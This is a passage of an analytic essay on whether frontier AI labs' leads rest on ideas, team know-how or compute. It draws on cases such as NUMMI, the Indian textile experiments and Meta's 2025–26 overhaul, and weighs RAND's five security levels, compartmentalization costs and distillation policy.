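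Gibbons and Henderson argue that many valuable practices depend on relational contracts. These are informal agreements that people keep because they expect to go on working together and would be worse off if they broke them. Courts can't enforce them because nobody can write down in advance exactly what each side should do.

Suppose a worker thinks of an improvement that would make their own job unnecessary. They will mention it only if they trust the company not to fire them for it. Let C be what the company gains each year while it keeps its promise. Let D be its gain in the year it breaks the promise, and P its yearly gain afterwards, when workers no longer cooperate. Keeping the promise pays if:

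C + C/r > D + P/r, or equivalently r < (C − P) / (D − C)

The yearly rate at which the company discounts the future is r, which is higher if the relationship may end soon. If C is $10 million, D is $30 million and P is zero, the company should keep its word as long as r is below 50%. A company that expected to close the plant next year might well break it. By the same logic, these agreements should be harder to sustain at an AI lab whose researchers often leave for competitors.

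Even an honest company has to make its promises clear. The drug company Merck wanted its scientists to help find new drugs but also to behave almost like academics, publishing papers and going to conferences. No rule could specify how many papers were enough. If a scientist published a lot and got no extra funding, they couldn't easily tell whether the manager had broken a promise or had good reason to doubt the research.

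AI labs probably depend on similar understandings. For example, a researcher who drops their own project to debug someone else's training run has to trust that managers will value the work. A thief could steal the lab's promotion policy without getting that trust.

### What General Motors saw at NUMMI

General Motors had much better access to Toyota's methods than most thieves could get. In 1984 the two companies started a joint venture called NUMMI at a plant in Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years earlier. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) says it had been one of GM's least productive plants. Unexcused absence had often exceeded 20%, and workers had more than 1,000 unresolved grievances.

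Toyota ran the new venture and agreed to rehire the union's entire leadership. When production began, 99% of the assembly workers had worked there for GM. NUMMI nevertheless reached about the same productivity and quality as Toyota's plants in Japan. The plant's two-year closure may have made its workers more willing to cooperate, but the change of management was probably the main cause of these results.

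Toyota expected each worker to learn six to eight jobs and to look for ways to improve the process. Anyone who saw a problem could pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. Stopping the line for a popular car could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit, so managers had to trust workers' judgement. Workers in turn had to trust that managers wouldn't punish them for an honest mistake.

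At first GM's managers thought Toyota's advantage came mostly from its tools and its inventory system. Jeffrey Liker, a professor who advised GM, recalled that a vice-president ordered a manager to photograph "every square inch" of NUMMI and make a GM plant look the same. The manager knew at once that this was hopeless, because he couldn't photograph motivation or good relations with the union. GM also introduced parts of the system at its Van Nuys plant, but got much less improvement there and soon closed it.

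GM took more than 20 years to adopt Toyota's practices consistently, even though it spent over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation between 1980 and 1985. That was more than Toyota and Honda were worth together.

NUMMI is good evidence that detailed knowledge of a rival's methods can be nearly useless without the organization to apply them. But GM was also in an unusually bad position to copy Toyota. Its managers had spent years denying that Toyota was better, and its workers had good reason to distrust them. In 1984 GM proposed more teamwork, and then a leaked memo suggested that it planned to use this to cut jobs. A young AI company would have less of this history to overcome.

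Toyota, meanwhile, had made its system work with GM's former employees. So organizational capital could move to a new place when people who already understood it were in charge.

### What consultants taught Indian weavers

NUMMI is one plant, and much besides its management changed there. *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports cleaner evidence from an experiment on large Indian textile firms. Bloom's team gave free management consulting to some plants and compared them with a control group. They chose the plants at random, so the best-run firms couldn't select themselves for the consulting.

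Productivity rose 17% in the first year. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, quality defects fell by about half, routine maintenance kept machines running longer, and incentive schemes improved attendance. Profits rose by an estimated $325,000 a year per plant. Firms seem not to have adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues went back nine years after the experiment and found that the plants had dropped about half of the practices but were still significantly better managed than the control group (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The 2018 working paper of the same title also found a lasting difference in performance. Innovation Growth Lab reports a 26.7% rise in the number of looms per employee.

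Many of the practices had spread to the same firms' other plants, but few had spread to other firms in the study. When plants dropped practices, it was often because a manager had left or the directors had too little time. So even fairly simple routines depended on particular people.

The experiment shows that consultants can teach some organizational capital within months. But the 17% gain is only about a quarter of the gap between good and bad American plants, or a tenth of a fivefold gap. Only 17 firms took part, and they learned basic practices such as maintaining machines and tracking defects. An AI lab that has never trained a large model might gain a lot from equally basic advice, but a lab a few months behind the leaders presumably follows it already.

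### Meta's attempt to buy a team

In 2025 Meta had money, chips and years of experience with large models, but it was falling behind. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the reception of Meta's Llama models as middling. If chips alone decided who led, Meta should have been doing better. Meta is therefore a good test of whether a frontier lab's skill moves with its people.

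That summer Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new lab. It also recruited leading researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, giving some of them very large pay packages. Fortune (2026) reports that the reorganization left staff feeling "whiplashed."

Meta released the lab's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (*Introducing Muse Spark*). It came fourth on Artificial Analysis' index, according to *Life After Llama*. *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.3 came third in September, ahead of OpenAI's models. In October, Muse Wonder Full tied for second with one Anthropic model, behind another, according to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026). Meta had gone from a disappointing model to joint second about 14 months after starting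 its overhaul.

Compute explains some of this. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the company trained its October models at a gigawatt-scale data centre, and attributes their better results on unfamiliar tasks to larger base models. The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg called them a "much larger" class of model.

The April model is better evidence about people and organization. Meta said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, according to Fortune (2026). Maverick was a year old by then, and at RAND's rate, methods across the field would have improved threefold in that year. That leaves a further gain of more than threefold to attribute to Meta's new team. But the 16- to 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing model would account for the whole gain. So Meta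 may only have returned to other labs' pace, though even that was an improvement.

It is hard to separate the new researchers' skill and experience from what they could remember of their old employers' methods. If Meta had lacked only a few ideas, it could probably have added them to its existing code and trained a better model within a few months. Instead it spent nine months rebuilding its model design, training methods and data selection. This suggests it needed more than a few ideas, though a new team might have chosen to start again anyway.

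Meta took a little over a year to acquire whatever it lacked, whereas GM took more than 20 years to adopt Toyota's practices. Like the Fremont plant, Meta put newcomers in charge and let them change how everyone worked. A lead that depends on organizational capital may therefore be safe from someone who copies files, but much less safe from a rich competitor that can hire the people who built it.

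### Google's recovery and xAI's start

Google's position in late 2022 suggests that leads depend on more than ideas and chips. Its researchers had invented the transformer, it made its own AI chips, and it employed many of the best people in the field. Yet when OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google had no comparable product on the market. It had a capable chatbot but had been reluctant to release it, so some of its lag was due to caution rather than a lack of skill.

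In April 2023 Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had worked largely separately. In 2024 it paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro reached first place in March 2025 in a popular ranking based on user votes. Google was still among the leaders a year later, when Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models ahead of Muse Spark, according to daily.dev.

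Organization probably mattered most for Google, because the company already had the other ingredients. But the merger also let Google devote more chips to one model, and its spending on data centres rose steeply over the same period.

Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with about a dozen researchers, many of them from OpenAI and Google. It had to build everything else from scratch. By its own account, it set up a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days. Its Grok 3 model took first place in the same user ranking in February 2025, 19 months after the company's launch.

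Compute is the best explanation for xAI's rise. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so xAI seems to have made up for weaker methods with more chips. Still, getting those chips working so quickly took organizational skill, and xAI later accused OpenAI of trying to hire away the people who had it. By October 2026, xAI was outside the top three places on Artificial Analysis' index, which were held by Anthropic and Meta.

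| Company | People | Compute | Organization | Time to reach the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Mostly the same, with some important hires | Already large, then pooled and expanded | Merged two labs | 28 months from ChatGPT's release |
| xAI | Recruited from other labs | Built one of the largest data centres | New company | 19 months from launch |
| Meta | New leader and many new researchers | Already large, then expanded | New lab | About 14 months from the start of its overhaul |

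Each company changed its people, compute and organization at about the same time, so none of the three cases isolates one cause. The companies also weren't equally far behind when they started. But all three reached the frontier in one to two and a half years, which would be surprising if the leaders' organizations were as hard to reproduce as Toyota's.

### Do AI labs fit the pattern?

The leading labs often change places. OpenAI was behind Meta on Artificial Analysis' index in September and October 2026 and ahead of it in November. If one lab had a large, lasting organizational advantage, its rivals shouldn't be able to overtake it so easily.

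Some of these changes come only from the timing of releases. If two equally good labs each release a better model every four months, two months apart, they will swap first place every two months even though neither has become better organized. Frequent changes of rank are therefore good evidence that no leading lab is far ahead of the others, but they don't show whether the leaders as a group have an advantage over everyone else.

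Several rich companies did stay behind that group, which suggests they lacked something money couldn't quickly buy. Apple decided in January 2026 to base its models on Google's Gemini. Amazon has enormous data centres, but its Nova models had not caught up with the leaders by the end of 2025. Meta was in the same position until its overhaul. But these companies may not have tried equally hard. Amazon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so it can profit from a frontier model without building one.

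Money also makes it hard to tell whether a company succeeds because of its researchers or its compute, since a company that can afford the most chips can usually afford the best researchers too. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

A better test would compare a well-run lab with few chips to a badly run lab with many. DeepSeek and Meta before its overhaul came fairly close to being such a pair. Even if data accounted for half of DeepSeek's 11-fold saving in chip-hours (on a logarithmic scale), the remaining saving would be about 3.3-fold, well above the typical productivity gap between good and bad American factories. DeepSeek's advantage didn't come from having more chips, but it could have come from a few clever methods or from a better team.

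## What each view implies for security policy

Labs and governments have to decide what to protect before anyone knows whether leads rest mostly on ideas, teams or chips. A wrong guess can do harm, because some measures that protect ideas also make teams less effective.

### What to protect first

If leads rest on a few compact ideas, a lab should worry most about who knows them. It would vet people before showing them its best methods, divide its research into compartments, and teach staff not to discuss work at parties. The government would make vetting easier. Toner told senators that state employment law may discourage the intensive vetting and monitoring needed for a serious effort against insider threats. She also asked the Justice Department to make sure slow security clearances don't keep AI company staff from seeing relevant intelligence.

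If leads rest on know-how, the main danger is that a rival hires the people who have it. CXMT and Meta both offered engineers a lot of money to move, and locking up documents wouldn't have stopped either company. A lab should therefore spend on keeping its teams together, through pay, computing time and managers whom researchers trust. A government should make it easy for skilled foreigners to come and stay.

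If leads rest on compute, export controls are the first priority, along with action against chip smuggling and the rental of chips abroad. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On average, a company's newest model is half a release interval old, so the longer gap would add about three months to Moonshot's lag even if each model were as good as before. However, this is Moonshot's own forecast, and the company has an interest in the debate over controls.

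Distillation also matters on the compute view because it saves compute. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales.

The table gives a rough judgment of how useful each measure would be if one answer were entirely right.

| Measure | If leads rest on ideas | If they rest on know-how | If they rest on compute |
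|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Basic security and staff training | Very useful | Useful | Useful |
| Strict compartmentalization | Very useful | Possibly harmful | Little use |
| Keeping and attracting researchers | Useful, since people who leave take ideas with them | Very useful | Some use |
| Chip export controls | Some use | Some use | Very useful |
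| Limits on distillation | Useful | Useful | Very useful |

Protecting the weights makes sense on every view, because a thief who copies them gets the product of the lab's ideas, skill and compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also treat weight security as the foundation for protecting insights.

Basic security is the next easiest choice. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could carry out several kinds of attack, mainly because companies make ordinary mistakes with passwords, settings and departing staff. Fixing those mistakes costs little and protects weights, code and customer data as well as secrets.

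Toner wants the FBI and intelligence agencies to find out how Chinese companies acquire American AI capabilities and whether the Chinese government helps them. Learning what the companies took and what they managed to do with it would also provide the best evidence yet on which view is right.

### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for algorithmic secrets, each designed for a stronger attacker. They illustrate the levels with Dr. Chen, who works on training data at an imaginary company. Another team there has a training recipe that saves a lot of compute, and she needs to know how its efficiency depends on the data. With no precautions in place, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.

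| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Secure logins, encryption, monitoring of important computers | She opens the other team's files and reads the full recipe |
| 2 | A skilled individual with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need to know, security training, exit procedures, whistleblower protection | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
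| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research | A member of the other team writes a summary without the recipe and sends it through a logged channel |
| 4 | A state operation with 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million | Isolated networks, separate encryption keys for each compartment, travel rules, shielded rooms | Two people approve the request, and she gets a copy that investigators could trace to her |
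| 5 | A state's top-priority operation with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion | Separate secure buildings, government-style clearance, no remote work | She doesn't know whom to ask, so administrators pass on her request and someone delivers a checked summary by hand |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The first two are mostly good ordinary practice. Level 3 begins to interfere with people's work, though defence contractors already follow similar rules.

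Under Level 4, researchers would do sensitive work on a network with no outside connection and leave their own devices outside secure areas. They would need permission for some foreign trips, have to report certain personal relationships, and submit papers and blog posts for review. Guards might search them on the way out. People in the most trusted jobs would have to take holidays and rotate duties so that someone else could notice anything odd in their work.

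Level 4 also rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. A frontier lab could run its own model inside the secure network, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with broad access might show one team another team's secrets. The lab would have to limit what each assistant could read. This could be a serious loss, given how much OpenAI's researchers said they valued their agents.

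At level 5, researchers on the most sensitive work belong to a single compartment and can work only inside its building. They may have to live on or near the site. Only people with clearance from one country can see the protected methods, so an American lab couldn't routinely share them with foreign colleagues. Even with these measures, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations.

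The paper doesn't recommend a security level, and a lab doesn't need the same level for everything. It might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. A lab that thinks it may one day need level 4 or 5 should start planning early, because secure buildings and clearance programmes can take years and may need government help.

The experts agreed on the lower levels but split over the higher ones. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential for defending against states. Only one of the 20 experts had expertise in AI research, so the levels are probably a better guide to what stops thieves than to how much the rules would burden a research team.

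### What compartments do to a team

Dr. Chen's question takes her a few minutes at level 1 and involves at least four other people at level 5. Research often needs a chain of such questions, where each depends on the last answer. If a problem takes five questions and each answer takes an hour, she finishes in a day. If each takes three days, she finishes in three weeks. (These times are invented.)

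Some questions would never come up. Cohen and Levinthal argued that an organization makes good use of knowledge only if people know which colleague could use it, but Dr. Chen can't find out who works in the other compartment. Hugging Face's team traced its faulty random seed quickly, partly because the same people could look at both the test scores and the code. If one group had seen only the scores and another only the code, each might have assumed that its own part was fine.

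Compartmentalization protects the ideas a lab already has, but it somewhat limits the exchanges through which staff learn to find and combine new ones. On the ideas view, the protection is usually worth this loss. On the know-how view, a lab could protect its existing methods very well while its teams get worse at developing new ones.

Los Alamos faced the same choice in 1943. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him to allow a regular colloquium where scientific staff could discuss the whole project. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who gave the Soviet Union the implosion design, both worked on implosion at the laboratory, so stricter compartments might have limited what else they learned without keeping that secret from them.

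A lab can reduce the damage by choosing its compartments well. People who debug the same training run could share one, while researchers working on a possible successor to the current method could have their own. Summaries like Dr. Chen's also help, since she needed to know how the recipe responded to different data but didn't need the recipe itself. Summaries work less well when nobody knows what is wrong, because nobody can say in advance which details matter.

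### Whether a 10% slowdown is worth it

Aschenbrenner argued that American labs would do better to move at 90% of full speed and keep all their secrets than to move at full speed and have everything stolen. The formula for a private edge, g^T, gives a way to test this claim.

Suppose methods improve threefold a year, each one leaks after three months, and the rival discovers nothing independently. The leader's edge is 3^(3/12), or about 1.3. Now suppose strict security makes secrets last 12 months but slows research by 10%:

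- The leader's methods improve by 3^0.9 a year, or 2.7 times instead of 3.
- Because the rival is a full year behind on methods, the edge is also 2.7.
- Over two years the leader's own methods improve by 3^1.8, or 7.2 times instead of 9.

The leader doubles its edge and loses a fifth of its two-year gain, which looks very favorable if judged only by its edge over one rival that copies everything. By that measure, even a 75% slowdown would be acceptable, because it would leave the edge at 1.3, no worse than before, even though the leader's methods would improve only 1.7-fold in two years. A lab also has customers and other competitors, so it can't judge security by that measure alone.

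The benefit also depends heavily on the rival discovering nothing independently. If the rival would find each method itself after six months, security can't keep that method from it for 12 months. The table holds the slowdown at 10% and changes only the time the rival needs to find each method.

| Time the rival needs to find a method itself | Edge with leaks after 3 months | Edge with strict security |
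|---|---|---|
| 12 months or more | 1.32 | 2.69 |
| 9 months | 1.32 | 2.10 |
| 6 months | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| 4 months | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| 3 months | 1.32 | 1.28 |

If rediscovery takes four months, the leader still gives up a fifth of its two-year gain for almost no benefit. If it takes three months, the leader's edge is smaller than if it had done nothing.

The leader fares even worse against a rival that does all its own research at full speed. That rival loses nothing when the leader's secrets become safer, and over two years it gains a factor of 9 / 7.2, or 1.25, on the slowed leader. The same is true of an American competitor that skips the security measures. Aschenbrenner recognised this and called it a tragedy of the commons, in which a slowdown that would hurt one lab could benefit the country if every lab accepted it. This is an argument for common rules, since a lab that slows down alone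 bears the whole loss.

Nobody has measured the 10% slowdown either, and it might be too high for level 3 and much too low for level 5. If the slowdown were 30% and the rival needed six months to find each method, the edge would be only about 1.5, and the leader's two-year gain would fall from 9 to 4.7.

Rivals seem to rediscover some methods much faster than others. Strict security would have done little to delay DeepSeek's first reasoning model, while a way of filtering data might stay hidden for years. A lab would therefore benefit more from guarding a few methods that are hard to find and hard to infer than from applying the same rules to everyone. If strict rules slowed a fifth of its researchers by 10%, and all researchers contributed equally, the lab's research would slow by only 2%.

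Aschenbrenner's claim is right if leaks are fast, rediscovery is slow and security measures slow research by about 10%. He also thought the slowdown was worth accepting because a lead of a year or two would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of a month or two would not. That is a reason to value a given lead more, but it doesn't affect how long secrets last.

### What labs and the government are doing

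AI labs are hiring people who used to work in counterintelligence. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia hired 16. Most salaries for these jobs range from $200,000 to $500,000. Even at $500,000 each, salaries for the 2026 hires at Anthropic and OpenAI would total less than $28 million a year, much less than the cost of a large training run. Salaries are therefore probably a small burden on a lab compared with any slowdown that security causes in its research.

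OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces," according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff for risks, and says it vets people strictly. In a stock market filing, it said people had sought jobs there under false identities and it expected more to try. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains employees to recognise spies' approaches, including romantic ones.

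Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This is a compromise between protecting secrets and sharing know-how, because researchers inside can presumably still talk to each other. It offers less protection against a leaker who already works in the building. Outsiders can't tell how secure any of these companies is, but the measures the companies describe look more like RAND's level 3 than its level 5.

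The US government has concentrated on chips and distillation. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese model developers on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. Companies provided most of the technical defence. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning, and separated its models more strictly from each other. In November the Commerce Department introduced a new rule, part of the clampdown that The Information reported.

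Toner warned in April that policies aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good. They might make American models harder for honest customers to use, or divert staff from detecting Chinese use of those models for cyberattacks. She preferred measures that help against several threats at once, such as clear antitrust guidance from the Justice Department. Companies already share some information about distillation, but their lawyers advise them to limit this for fear of breaking antitrust law. Clear guidance would let them share more, about hacking as well as distillation.

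The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, seems to do little about theft. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. It mentions stopping a company's models from hacking other people's systems, but not stopping others from stealing the models or the methods behind them.

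The accord is also voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could later add security against theft, which the auditors could then check. Common standards would also ease Aschenbrenner's commons problem, though a voluntary promise is a weak way to hold competitors to a slowdown.

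### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can also hide risks from people outside the company. A lab that protects its methods from spies may find it convenient to cite security as a reason for hiding its safety problems from the public too.

Toner argues that the two kinds of information overlap very little. She would like labs to disclose:

- the results of tests of what their models can do and how dangerous they are
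- the goals they train their models to pursue
- their reasons for thinking their precautions are good enough
- how far they use AI to do their own AI research.

She also wants legal protection for employees who report dangers. None of this requires a lab to publish its network designs, training recipes, data or weights, which are what a rival would most want. A lab could give sensitive details only to the government, or let an independent auditor examine them on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. She adds that spies can already try to reach these details on company computers, so storing them on a secure government system might not add much risk.

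Her argument is convincing for most safety information, but some of that information could also help rivals. They could learn from an unreleased model's test results that a new approach works, especially if the results showed a sudden jump in one ability. That risk is a good reason to use auditors and delay publication, but it doesn't justify disclosing nothing.

Strict compartments could also weaken scrutiny inside a lab. A safety researcher who can't see how another team trained a model may not know what to test for. Staff who have signed several confidentiality agreements may be unsure what they can report, so RAND sensibly includes whistleblower protection as early as level 2.

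Suspicion of foreign-born researchers is a different kind of harm. A week after the arrest at OpenAI in October, the conservative site Hot Air published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026). An accusation against one engineer is almost no evidence about other foreign-born researchers, but a headline like that can still affect how people treat them.

Even careful screening produces many false alarms when spies are rare. In a lab with 1,000 staff, Dean's guess that 0.5% are leaking would mean five leakers. A screening programme that flags 80% of leakers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else (both rates are invented for illustration) would flag four leakers and about 50 innocent people. This may be acceptable if the lab treats each flag as a reason to look more closely. If it fires everyone flagged, it loses about 50 innocent employees and still misses one leaker.

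Excluding people by nationality is much cruder. If 400 of the 1,000 were foreign nationals, and all five leakers were among them, a ban would remove 395 innocent people. It also wouldn't stop an American from selling secrets. Toner asks for "a scalpel" that identifies particular people who shouldn't have access to sensitive secrets, and rejects a "sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures," because foreign nationals contribute so much to American AI. RAND's level 5 requires clearance from a single country, which would be hard to reconcile with Toner's position unless the level covered only a very small part of a lab's work.

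On the know-how view, the most serious drawback of security rules is that researchers who find them insulting or tiresome can leave. The best-known example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials took away his security clearance because they suspected him of communist ties, and in 1955 they let him leave for China, where he led missile development. China would probably have built missiles without him, but it would have had to start with less experienced people.
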